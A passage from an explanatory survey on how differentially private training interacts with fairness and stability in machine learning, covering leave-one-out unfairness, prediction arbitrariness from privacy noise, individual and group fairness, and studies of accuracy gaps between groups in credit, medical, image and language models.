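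Unstable predictions also raise legal problems. European data protection law requires lenders that automate their decisions to give applicants meaningful information about the logic involved, which would be hard to do for Mr X's application. Police in the United States need probable cause for an arrest, and a face-recognition match is weak evidence if one unrelated photograph in the training data could reverse it. Black and Fredrikson accept that arbitrary predictions may do no harm when little is at stake.

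### Leave-one-out unfairness

Black and Fredrikson turn the complaint into a number. Let S be the training set, S∖i the same set without record i, and h_S the model that the lender trains on S. The leave-one-out unfairness of a person x is

max over i and k of | Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_S∖i(x) = k] |,

where k runs over the possible labels and i over the training records. The probabilities come from the random choices made in training, so the definition compares two probabilities and not two trained models. If training has no randomness, each probability is 0 or 1. The woman's leave-one-out unfairness is then 1 if removing some record would change her answer, and 0 otherwise.

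The maximum over records matters because an average could hide a few people whose answers are very unstable. The definition detects arbitrary treatment, but it misses consistent discrimination because it ignores whether the prediction is correct. If the lender refuses every member of the small group, no matter which record it leaves out, each of them has a leave-one-out unfairness of zero.

DP limits this quantity directly, because the limit on |p − p′| from the previous section holds for every applicant and every record, including the record that affects her prediction most.

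### Retraining without one record

To find out how common the problem is, Black and Fredrikson trained neural networks on five datasets. German Credit, which records whether people are creditworthy, and Adult both concern money. The others are Seizure (recordings of brain activity), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in ten classes) and Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the network decides whether two photographs show the same person.

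For each dataset they trained one network on the full training set and 100 more (50 for the faces), each with one record left out. They used the same random seed every time and switched off the random behaviour of the graphics processors, so in most of the experiments only the missing record could change a prediction. They counted a person as affected if at least one of these networks gave a different prediction for that person from the network trained on the full set.

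The affected share ranged from about 4% to 77%. It was about 7% on German Credit, 10% on Adult and 77% on the faces. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 7%, which does not match its results.) Every record they removed changed the prediction for at least one other person. They tried only 100 of the roughly 15,000 training records on Adult, so the share that some record could affect is probably higher. The figure for faces is less certain because the training program assembled pairs of photographs as it ran, which added a second source of variation. A smaller experiment with fixed pairs gave similar results at lower accuracy.

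Single removals also had large effects. Changing one image altered 12% of the face-matching predictions, while accuracy moved by less than 2%. In one case, removing a person from the data lowered the network's confidence that two other people matched from 0.84 to 0.07. On Adult, removing a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree. The network had predicted with 0.87 confidence that she earned more than $50,000, but after his removal it predicted that she did not.

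When a tiny change to a neural network flips people's predictions, many of those people are not borderline cases. Black and Fredrikson found that, on most datasets, many of the affected people had received a prediction with more than 90% confidence. A lender using a neural network therefore can't fully defend these flips by saying that every cut-off leaves some people just above it, and that a tiny change to the model must flip a few of them. That defence fits linear models well. They affected far fewer people on every dataset except the faces, where the linear model was right only 58% of the time. On all but Fashion-MNIST, they were also within 10 percentage points of 50% confidence for everyone affected.

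Ordinary measures of quality did not show how many people were affected. The German Credit network had a gap of 25 points between training and test accuracy, and 7% of people were affected, while the Adult network had a gap of about 3 points, and 10% were affected. More data did not reliably help either, since the affected shares for Fashion-MNIST, with 60,000 training records, and German Credit, with 800, were within a point of each other.

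Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, so that small changes to an input no longer change its answer. It roughly doubled the affected share on most datasets and nearly tripled it on German Credit. On Adult, one adversarially trained network affected about 25% of people, although its training and test accuracy were almost equal. A model that gives the same answer when an applicant's details change slightly can therefore still give a different one when the training data change.

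### When noise decides instead

Black and Fredrikson did not test private models. Their bound implies that such models would have little leave-one-out unfairness at small ε. DP stabilises the probability of each answer, but the woman receives one answer from one model, which can still depend on chance. A lender that tosses a fair coin for every applicant has ε = 0 and no leave-one-out unfairness, yet if it decided her case twice, the two answers would differ half the time.

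The same is true of useful models. Suppose she has a 90% chance of approval with Mr X's record in the data, and ε = 0.1. Without his record, her chance must lie between 88.9% and 91.0%. If the lender trains one model with his record and another without it, using fresh noise each time, the two models will disagree about her between 17.2% and 18.8% of the time. If the lender trains both models with his record, they will disagree 18% of the time. The noise leaves his record with almost no effect on her chance of approval, but it makes the decision itself vary from one training run to the next.

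Using the same noise in both runs, as in the fixed-seed experiments, would make the two models look more alike. But if the lender published both, anyone could subtract one from the other and see Mr X's influence without any noise to hide it.

Black and Fredrikson concede that the same complaint applies to a decision that depends on the random seed. They trained each network with 100 different seeds and found that changing the seed flipped about as many predictions as removing records did, though it flipped more on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST and fewer on Adult and Seizure. The predictions of ordinary neural networks are therefore somewhat arbitrary even before anyone adds noise for privacy.

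Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models, or repeated runs of one training method, give the same person different answers. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of it private training causes. If a share p of the possible models approves a person, two independent models disagree about that person with probability 2p(1 − p). The paper doubles this number, so that 1 means the decision is as random as a fair coin toss and 0 means the models all agree.

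They used four small credit and medical datasets. For each value of ε, they trained 5,000 logistic regression models on the same records, changing only the random noise. The method was objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the quantity that training minimises. Logistic regression without privacy has a single best model here, so privacy noise caused all the disagreement. The table shows the average disagreement over the test records, with δ = 0. The figure in brackets is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

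| Dataset | Training records | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card approval | 489 | 1.00 (52.2%) | 0.99 (55.2%) | 0.93 (62.4%) |
| Dermatology | 268 | 0.96 (62.2%) | 0.89 (70.4%) | 0.70 (82.7%) |
| Contraceptive choice | 1,104 | 0.90 (57.5%) | 0.73 (62.5%) | 0.37 (68.5%) |
| Mammography | 622 | 0.62 (75.6%) | 0.44 (80.4%) | 0.25 (84.6%) |

On the mammography data at ε = 1, two models trained on the same records would give an average patient different diagnoses 22% of the time. For one 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour, about 84% of the models classified the tumour correctly at ε = 2.5, but only 58% did at ε = 0.5.

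These training sets are tiny, and the credit models were close to guessing, so the table probably overstates what a lender with 12,000 records would see. The effect was milder when Kulynych and colleagues used DP-SGD to train 50 networks at each privacy level on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. At ε = 2.22 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the average disagreement was 0.11 and the median was zero, but one image in twenty had a disagreement of 0.81 or more, meaning its prediction was nearly random.

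Better accuracy would not necessarily solve the problem. In an experiment with artificial data, private models were only one percentage point less accurate than the best non-private model, yet their disagreement reached 0.8 on some points where the non-private method had none.

For output perturbation, which adds noise to the finished weights, Kulynych and colleagues derive the disagreement exactly. With normal noise, the share of models that approve an applicant is Φ(s/τ), where s is the score from the noise-free model, τ is the standard deviation of the noise in that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the previous section's example, τ was about 0.076 at ε = 1. An applicant with a score of 0.2 has a 55% chance of repaying, according to the noise-free model. If the lender approves anyone above 50%, more than 99% of the possible models approve her at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1,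 the noise is ten times larger and only about 60% do. The stricter setting reduces the maximum effect of one record on anyone's chance of approval from about 9 percentage points to about 1, but it raises her risk of refusal from under 1% to about 40%.

Noise can also affect predictions for some groups more than others. On the contraceptive data, predictions for people aged 16 to 30 depended more on noise than predictions for people between 30 and 40. The difference shrank as ε fell, but only because predictions for everyone became nearly random.

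### Can the lender remove the randomness?

Training many models and averaging them does not reduce the noise for a given privacy budget, because every run uses the same records and the privacy losses add up. Under basic composition, 25 models at ε = 1 each have a total ε of 25. If the lender instead splits ε = 1 evenly between 25 models, output perturbation needs 25 times as much noise in each. Averaging reduces that noise by a factor of five, which leaves five times as much as in a single model at ε = 1. With Gaussian noise, which composes better, the averaged model has exactly as much noise as one model trained with the whole budget. More data does help, because the noise in output perturbation is inversely proportional to the number of records. With 120,000 past applicants, the lender could have ε = 0.1 with the noise it now needs for ε = 1.

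The lender could also keep its single model and warn the people whose answers are unstable. Kulynych and colleagues point out that this can leak private data, because measuring the disagreement means retraining on the records without protection. If the lender publishes the result, or declines to decide certain cases because of it, that reveals something about those records. The researchers leave open whether anyone can compute disagreement privately and still get useful numbers. For now, they recommend measuring disagreement before deployment and reconsidering the model if it is high.

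Output perturbation offers a partial solution. The size of the noise is public, since it depends only on ε, the penalty and the number of records. The lender can therefore compare it with the distance between an applicant's published score and the cut-off. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, the noise may well have pushed a score across the cut-off if the score is within 0.15 of it, about two standard deviations of the noise, and a person could review that case. DP-SGD has no such simple formula for the effect of its noise, because it adds noise at every step and training can amplify it.

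Some people might defend the randomness of DP training by comparing it to a lottery, which is a fairer way to choose among equally qualified candidates for one job than alphabetical order. Kulynych and colleagues reply that DP training holds its lottery only once. Two applicants with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances before training, but afterwards the lender uses one fixed model for every case, and everyone just below its cut-off is refused, as they would be under an alphabetical rule. The defence is better suited to private prediction, where the lender adds fresh noise to each answer.

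Another defence comes from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who worry that if every institution uses the same rule, they will all shut out the same people. Suppose five lenders would all refuse an applicant, but adding noise gives the applicant a 40% chance of approval at each. If the lenders draw their noise independently, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 8%. The value of this second chance depends on the setting. A patient who gets different diagnoses from different hospitals may be treated late or treated for a disease they do not have.

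### Similar datasets and similar people

Individual fairness has the same form as DP, but it compares people instead of datasets. Dwork and colleagues make the match exact by measuring the distance between two sets of outcome probabilities as the logarithm of the largest ratio between them. With this distance, individual fairness and pure DP are both Lipschitz conditions, meaning that outputs can differ at most in proportion to how much the inputs differ.

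A rule can satisfy the condition for datasets without satisfying it for people. Suppose the lender approves everyone who earns more than a cut-off of $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000. To choose the cut-off, it counts the mistakes m that each would have made on past applicants, then picks one of the three at random with probability proportional to e^(−εm/2). This is the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. Changing one record changes each count by at most 1, so the choice satisfies pure DP.

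Now suppose the $40,000 cut-off made 100 fewer mistakes than either of the others. At ε = 1, the lender picks it in practically every run, so repeated runs agree, and Mr X's record has no noticeable effect. The lender still refuses an applicant who earns $39,990 and approves one who earns $40,010. If the metric treats $20 of income as a trivial difference, this rule violates individual fairness almost as badly as any rule could, despite being private, stable and consistent.

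Dwork and colleagues use the same mechanism to make decisions individually fair, but it chooses among people instead of cut-offs. It replaces each person x with a randomly chosen person y, with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)), and gives x the decision y would have received. Suppose the metric counts every $1,000 of income as a distance of 0.1, and people are evenly spread along the income scale. The mechanism is then equivalent to adding Laplace noise with a scale of $10,000 to the applicant's income. The applicants on $39,990 and $40,010 have approval chances of 49.95% and 50.05%. Someone on $60,000, who was certain of approval before, now has a 93% chance.

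The outcome probabilities of two people at distance d can differ by a factor of up to e^(2d), because the sum we divide by to make each person's probabilities add up to 1 also differs between them. The paper gives the factor as e^d, which is true in the evenly spread case. A lender that wants e^d in general should halve the distance in the formula.

The drawback of the mechanism is that people receive decisions meant for someone else. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average distance between a person and their replacement stays below a constant if no two people are too close together and the metric has a small doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is the smallest k for which any ball can be covered by 2^k balls of half its radius, and it roughly counts the independent ways in which people can differ. Their upper limit on the average distance grows exponentially with k. They also show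 that for some metrics, every fair rule of this kind has an average distance at least proportional to k. A metric that considers many features of an applicant can therefore make the decisions much less accurate.

Individual fairness and consistency conflict near a cut-off. A lender can treat similar applicants alike there only by giving them both an uncertain answer, which Kulynych and colleagues count as disagreement. The two kinds of stability also differed in an experiment by Black and Fredrikson. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over many slightly altered copies of the input and guarantees individual fairness for certain metrics. On most of their datasets, smoothing changed the share of people affected by removing a training record by less than one percentage point.

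### Keeping a fair classifier stable

A lender might instead impose a group fairness criterion and then try to make the result stable. Without the second step, the model's fairness can depend on the sample. Huang and Vishnoi took up this problem after Sorelle Friedler and colleagues trained several fair classifiers on ten random splits of the Adult data. For one method, the ratio between the two sexes' rates of favourable predictions had a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points across splits, so a single test could misrepresent how fair the method was.

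To fix this, Huang and Vishnoi keep the fairness constraint and add the previous section's penalty on large weights to the training objective. A heavier penalty makes the classifier more stable but moves it further from the best fair one. Suppose the lender has 12,000 records scaled to length at most 1, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, and a best fair classifier whose weights have length at most 5. With the most favourable penalty in their bound, one record can change the loss on any applicant by at most 0.046, and expected loss is at most 0.091 higher than that of the best fair classifier.

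The proof assumes that the fairness constraint stays the same when a record changes. In practice, developers usually calculate the constraint from the training data. Changing one of the lender's 2,000 records from the small group would shift that group's measured approval rate, and so the constraint, more than the same change would in the large group. The bound does not cover this effect.

In their experiments on Adult, they extended three earlier methods that aim at demographic parity and trained every version on 50 random samples. The table shows the lower group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the higher group's, without the penalty and with the heaviest one (λ = 0.05). A ratio of 1 means demographic parity.

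| Original method | Race, no penalty | Race, λ = 0.05 | Sex, no penalty | Sex, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | 0.577 | 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.469 |
| Goel and colleagues | 0.558 | 0.753 | 0.275 | 0.234 |
| Kamishima and colleagues | 0.571 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.128 |

The penalty made the first method fairer and the third much less fair. With the third method, the standard deviation of the ratio for sex fell from 0.011 to 0.005, and the ratio itself also halved. A developer who retrained that classifier would get almost the same result every time, with women about an eighth as likely as men to receive the favourable prediction. The best ratio in the table is still below the 80% threshold commonly used in US discrimination law. Accuracy changed little for any method, so the developer could not have detected the unfairness from accuracy or stability.

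### When the applicants change

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, September 2026) instead defines fairness itself as a kind of stability. It holds the trained model fixed, varies the population the model is applied to, and calls the model fair if its predictions, taken as a whole, change little under a chosen class of variations.

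Of the lender's 120 new applicants, the model approved 50% of the large group and 40% of the small one. If the small group's share of applicants rises from 0% to 100% while the people within each group stay the same, the overall approval rate falls in a straight line from 50% to 40%. The largest possible change is the 10-point gap between the groups' approval rates. The overall rate would stay constant only if those two rates were equal, which is demographic parity. To obtain equal opportunity, Taturyan and colleagues vary the mix of groups only among people who would repay. The lender approved 75% of those people in each group, so their approval rate stays constant. For individual fairness, they shift each person's details by a small distance and require the prediction to change at most in proportion to that distance.

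This adds little as a definition of group fairness, because the amount of instability always equals the familiar gap between groups. It is useful in practice because it also requires the overall rate to stay near a chosen target for every mix of groups. A model can have a small gap and still approve too many or too few people wherever the lender uses it.

To meet both requirements, Taturyan and colleagues train 30 logistic regression models on differently weighted versions of the data and look for the combination of models with the lowest error that satisfies the constraint. They tested the method on Adult, on COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and on US census survey data, where they trained in California and tested in 11 other states. The method's overall rate was closest to the target in all 11 states. The rate still varied somewhat with the racial mix, because the people within each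 group also differ between states, while the theory assumes they don't. On Adult with demographic parity, the method lost more accuracy than its competitors when all of them had to reach a small gap.

This kind of stability isn't directly connected to privacy. The lender's model could be trained with DP at any ε and still have its 10-point gap, because DP limits the effect of each past record but doesn't limit how much the approval rate varies with the mix of new applicants. Conversely, a lender could equalise the two rates exactly with a method that lets Mr X's record decide the woman's case.

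## Do privately trained models serve some groups worse?

Clipping and noise usually lower accuracy, but the definition of DP doesn't require the loss to be equal across the lender's two groups. Most of it could fall on the small group, and early experiments with DP-SGD showed this pattern. In some later experiments with better-trained models, private training widened the gaps between groups very little, and in others the effect depended on the dataset and the fairness measure.

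### The first evidence

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that DP-SGD can widen accuracy gaps. Their clearest experiment used the handwritten digits of MNIST. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. A network trained without privacy recognised 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. A network trained with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶ recognised 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s, so the accuracy gap grew from 2 to 21 percentage points. When they left only 50 images of the 8, the private network could not learn the digit at any ε below 10.

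They also trained a classifier to guess gender from photographs, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training lowered accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. They then trained an age classifier on 60,000 photographs and compared its accuracy across 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour. The private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most for the groups on which the non-private model was already least accurate.

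A third test classified tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Models with ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99 were almost perfect on the first group but lost far more accuracy than the non-private model on the second. Because the private model trained too slowly on the original tweets, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added an emoji to about 90% of them that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. The private models may therefore have done worse on the second group because they failed to learn a rare emoji, not because they failed to understand the dialect.

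Group size did not fully explain which groups private training hurt. A private classifier of nature photographs, trained at ε = 4.67, was much worse than the non-private one on most of the rare classes, but it did well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare. In a model that predicts the next word in Reddit posts, private training hurt users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. It helped users with extremely small vocabularies because the private model tends to predict very common words.

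Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured only accuracy and left other fairness criteria to later work. They attribute the accuracy gaps to the combination of clipping and noise, since the network still recognised 93% of the 8s when only one of the two was applied.

### Hospital data

In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues looked for the same effect in health care. They compared white and Black patients using records of 21,877 intensive-care stays from the MIMIC-III database, and men and women using 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They measured the gaps between groups in AUC, positive prediction rate (demographic parity), true-positive rate (equal opportunity) and true-negative rate. DP-SGD had little effect on any of these gaps.

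This is weak evidence that private training is fair, because private training lowered the AUC on every task and left some models hardly better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Task | Model | AUC without privacy | AUC with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.60 (ε = 3.54) |
| Death in intensive care | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.53 (ε = 2.65) |
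| Need for a drug that raises blood pressure | Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.77 (ε = 0.94) |
| 14 diseases on chest X-rays | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.49 (ε = 0.84) |

A model that performs at chance does so for every group, so the gaps between groups are small. The X-ray model also had an AUC of only 0.51, close to chance, even with ε at about 174,000, which is too large to offer meaningful privacy. Much of its drop in performance therefore probably came from unsuitable training settings.

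Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that private training can cause a harm the usual fairness measures miss. They estimated how much each group's training records helped or hurt the logistic regression's predictions of death for each test patient. Without privacy, the most helpful records for Black test patients were those of other Black patients, but at ε = 3.54 they were those of white patients. They worry that this repeats a familiar problem in medicine, where clinical trials of mostly white men determine the treatment of everyone else.

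The averages only partly support this claim. The average influence of Black patients' records on Black test patients fell from 0.44 to 0.12, where positive numbers mean that the records helped. But the average influence of white patients' records fell further, from 0.48 to −0.40, so those records became harmful on average. All these averages are small compared with their standard deviations, which range from 1.4 to 4.1.

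### Three ways to compare

Whether private training widens the accuracy gap between groups depends on the non-private model used for comparison. In the earlier example, private training cut the lender's accuracy from 85% to 82% for the large group and from 84% to 75% for the small one. The lender could have reached these figures in several ways.

| Comparison | How the lender trains the two models | What it learns |
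|---|---|---|
| Equal settings | It uses the same learning rate, batch size and so on for both, usually the settings that suit the ordinary model | What happens if it adds privacy and changes little else |
| Best settings | It tunes each model separately | What applicants lose if it switches to the best private model it can find |
| Equal overall accuracy | It stops training the ordinary model early, when its overall accuracy matches the private model's | Whether private training divides the errors between groups differently from ordinary training that is just as inaccurate |

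The private model classifies 81% of all applicants correctly. If an ordinary model with 81% accuracy also had a 7-point gap, the lender could attribute the gap to low overall accuracy. That wouldn't justify the gap, because the small group would still be worse off with the private model than with a fully trained ordinary model.

The MNIST experiment compared models at equal settings. The hospital study compared its private models with ordinary models that had higher overall accuracy.

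### Equal overall accuracy

*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) makes the strongest case that private training need not widen accuracy gaps. The researchers first trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common. Their private network classified about 81% of test images correctly at ε = 8, compared with about 93% for their ordinary network, and had larger accuracy gaps between classes. But when they stopped training the ordinary network at about 80% accuracy, the gaps were similar. Cats were the hardest class, and at any given overall accuracy the private networks recognised them at least as well as the ordinary ones did.

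This result did not hold when a class was very rare. Berrada and colleagues removed 90% of the cats from the training data, leaving about 500. The private network then classified about 75% of images correctly overall but never labelled one as a cat. Cars are much easier to recognise. With 25% or 50% of the cars left, the private network recognised cars as well as an ordinary network with the same overall accuracy, but with 10% left it did much worse. The MNIST experiment kept about 9% of the 8s, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. A lender's private model might serve a group adequately at one size and badly at a slightly smaller one, and no one knows the threshold in advance.

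A single measurement of a gap may also be misleading. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 networks at each privacy level, changing only the random seed, and the accuracy for each class varied so much that they could not tell which class was worst. In some runs the private network labelled only about 45% of the cats correctly. Class accuracy varied much less among ordinary networks whose training was stopped at the same overall accuracy. Averaging each network's parameters over the course of training reduced the variation without weakening the privacy guarantee, because DP-SGD's guarantee already covers every intermediate version of the model.

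How classes rank against each other can also change with ε. Cats were the hardest class at every privacy level, but deer did worse than dogs when ε was below about 4 and better when it was above. A lender that measured the gaps between groups at ε = 8 would need to measure them again after tightening privacy to ε = 1.

### Pretrained models and chest X-rays

Berrada and colleagues then returned to chest X-rays, with a method that avoids much of the loss of accuracy from private training. They first trained a network with 72 million parameters, without privacy, on 14 million public photographs of ordinary objects. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training) with DP-SGD on two sets of X-rays. The results were far better than those of the hospital study's X-ray model, although the datasets differ.

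| Dataset | X-rays | AUC at ε = 1 | AUC at ε = 8 | AUC without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,000 | 86.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,000 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 81.1% |

They subtracted each patient group's AUC from the AUC for all patients and averaged the results over 20 training runs. The groups were defined by age, sex, race, type of insurance, and some combinations of these. At ε = 8, the private model had larger gaps for some groups and smaller gaps for others, and the average difference was close to zero. They conclude that accurate private models do not systematically make gaps worse.

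Their more detailed results are less reassuring. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest gaps among race groups and between the sexes were smaller without privacy, but the largest gaps among age and insurance groups were bigger. A hospital mainly worried about race would therefore reach a different conclusion from one mainly worried about age. The largest gaps also grew as ε fell from 8 to 0.5.

AUC also doesn't account for the cut-off at which a doctor would act on the model's score. Two groups can have the same AUC while the model misses a larger share of illnesses in one of them, which would violate equal opportunity. Berrada and colleagues chose AUC to isolate the effect of training, and they note that earlier, non-private X-ray models underdiagnosed Black and Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. A private model can therefore be unfair even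 if its gaps between groups are no larger than those of a non-private model.

The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the public photographs. It also treats each X-ray as a separate record, so a patient with several X-rays has weaker protection than ε = 8.

### Best settings for each model

Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, argue that earlier studies made private models look unfair by training them with settings that suited non-private ones. They used five tabular datasets: Adult, COMPAS, law-school records (LSAC), and two US census survey datasets, on income and employment. For each dataset, they searched for the network design and training settings with the best overall AUC, once without privacy and once with DP-SGD.

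They compared three models. One was the best non-private model, one used the same settings with DP-SGD, and one was the best private model. They divided people by both sex and race and reported the difference between the best-off and worst-off group. These are their results for two of the datasets, in percentage points:

| Dataset and measure | Non-private | Private, same settings | Private, best settings |
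|---|---|---|---|
| Census income: AUC gap | 25.5 | 35.0 | 22.3 |
| Census income: demographic parity gap | 42.2 | 61.1 | 25.6 |
| Census income: equalized odds gap | 43.6 | 85.0 | 37.6 |
| Adult: AUC gap | 12.6 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Adult: demographic parity gap | 27.5 | 46.8 | 23.8 |
| Adult: equalized odds gap | 78.5 | 80.1 | 80.0 |

The best private model had a smaller demographic parity gap than the non-private one on all five datasets, a smaller equalized odds gap on four and a smaller AUC gap on three. Its overall AUC was usually only about one percentage point lower. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise may stop a model from overfitting, which could help small groups.

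The best private models still had demographic parity gaps of 17 to 37 points, so most of them were fairer than before but not fair. The equalized odds gap on Adult was exactly 80.0 points in all ten runs of the best private model, probably because a few people in one tiny group determined it. The search for good settings also used the private data, so although the final model was trained at ε = 5, the researchers estimate the total at ε = 27. The model with reused settings still did worse on most measures, even though it was trained at the full ε = 27.

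Poor tuning cannot explain every earlier result. In the MNIST experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the learning rate that worked best for the private network and tried several combinations of clipping and noise for each ε. The accuracy gap was at least 20 points every time.

### Does tuning remove the gap reliably?

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested the claim about tuning on a wider range of data and measures. They kept Adult, COMPAS, LSAC and the census employment data, and added MNIST with about 90% of the 8s removed and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Each dataset had only two groups. They trained the models five times for each setting at ε = 5 and tried up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. When they reused the non-private settings for the private model, they still chose the best clipping length, which gave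 that model a better chance of performing well than in the earlier study.

Each cell in the table shows three gaps in percentage points, first for the non-private model, then for the private model with reused settings, and last for the private model with the most accurate settings.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | 11.3 → 12.0 → 11.8 | 17.1 → 18.3 → 16.8 | 6.6 → 8.2 → 6.5 |
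| COMPAS | Men, women | 4.9 → 11.5 → 2.7 | 26.4 → 5.0 → 27.0 | 24.4 → 7.3 → 28.5 |
| Census employment | With and without difficulty seeing | 0.8 → 0.5 → 0.7 | 38.5 → 41.4 → 41.0 | 41.8 → 47.7 → 47.6 |
| CelebA | With and without glasses | 5.4 → 9.1 → 9.3 | 39.9 → 39.1 → 39.1 | 17.1 → 26.9 → 25.4 |
| MNIST | Digits 2 and 8 | 8.8 → 33.4 → 36.3 | – | – |

With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap on four of the six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and MNIST. Tuning the private model raised its overall accuracy on all six datasets but removed the extra gap only on COMPAS. On Adult it narrowed the gap slightly, and on CelebA and MNIST it made no significant difference. Tuning did not improve any of the fairness measures on the census employment data.

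Demelius and colleagues also ran significance tests on the results of Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. Reusing the non-private settings significantly widened the AUC gap on only two of the five datasets, census income and Adult. Tuning fixed this for census income but not for Adult.

They still recommend tuning private models directly. Private models that reused a non-private model's settings had unpredictable gaps between groups, even when the non-private model was very accurate. Private models chosen for their own accuracy had more consistent gaps, and higher accuracy usually came with a smaller accuracy gap. Their ε of 5 doesn't count the privacy lost by trying many settings. They also ran many significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few of the differences may be due to chance.

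### When the measures disagree

On COMPAS, whether private training and tuning appear to make a model fairer depends on the fairness measure. With reused settings, private training more than doubled the accuracy gap between men and women, from 4.9 to 11.5 points, but cut the demographic parity gap from 26.4 points to 5.0. The model was right only 55% of the time and hardly ever predicted re-arrest, so men and women had almost the same rate of positive predictions. But women in the data were re-arrested less often than men, so a model that nearly always predicts no re-arrest is right more often about women. Tuning made the model useful again and reduced the accuracy gap to 2.7 points, but the demographic parity gap rose back to 27.0.

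The census employment data shows the opposite pattern. The accuracy gap between people with and without difficulty seeing was below one point for all three models. But the models made different kinds of mistakes about the two groups, which a study that measured only accuracy would have missed. The equalized odds gap was already 41.8 points without privacy and rose to about 48 points with it.

On CelebA, where the model guesses a person's gender, the demographic parity gap between people with and without glasses was about 39 or 40 points whether or not training was private. About 80% of the people with glasses were men, compared with 39% of those without, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 41 points, and the gap has little to do with fairness. The accuracy and equalized odds gaps grew with privacy, and tuning did not bring them back down.

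The studies therefore disagree partly because they measured different things. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduced accuracy for small groups, while Santana de Oliveira and colleagues reported their most consistent improvements in demographic parity, which can improve when a model becomes less accurate.

### Language models and image generators

Large language models are harder to compare because few developers have pretrained one privately. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) compared VaultGemma-1B with two non-private models from Google's Gemma series on four kinds of test. They describe VaultGemma-1B, which has one billion parameters and ε = 2, as the only publicly available language model pretrained with DP-SGD.

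In the first kind, the researchers checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a sentence with a stereotype or to a similar sentence without one. An unbiased model would prefer each about half the time, and VaultGemma was closer to this than the non-private models. The improvement did not carry over reliably to the other three kinds of test:

- continuing a text about men or women, or about white or Black people
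- answering questions that don't contain enough information to identify the right answer, where a biased model falls back on a stereotype
- predicting income, re-arrest or credit risk from a written description of a person, which Tenorio and colleagues scored for accuracy, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds

The predictions about people depended heavily on which example records the researchers put in the prompt, so they reveal little about the model itself.

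The comparison is also limited because no otherwise identical non-private version of VaultGemma was available. One comparison model has the same number of parameters but belongs to a newer generation, and the other belongs to the same generation but is twice as large. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of privacy from these differences. VaultGemma may also have weaker stereotypes partly because it learned less from its training text in general.

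Private fine-tuning can have the opposite effect. Tenorio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Srivastava and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a model with DP could make its text more stereotyped because it reduced the influence of examples that contradict the stereotype.

*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) examines diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, at several privacy levels. It defines fairness as equal loss of image quality across groups, measured against the same kind of model without privacy. Some underrepresented groups lost more quality than others, but the pattern was not universal, and a group's share of the training data did not fully explain its loss.

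## What causes the accuracy gap between groups?

Unlike ordinary training, private training clips each record's gradient and adds noise. Neither step uses the applicants' group membership, but both can reduce accuracy more for the lender's small group than for its large one. The explanation has to come from the training method and the data, because the definition of DP doesn't provide one. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) points out that the limits from group privacy are too weak to predict which groups will lose accuracy.

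### Noise and group size

If the lender publishes the sizes of two groups as private counts at ε = 0.5, the Laplace noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. That is 0.14% of a group of 2,000 but 14% of a group of 20.

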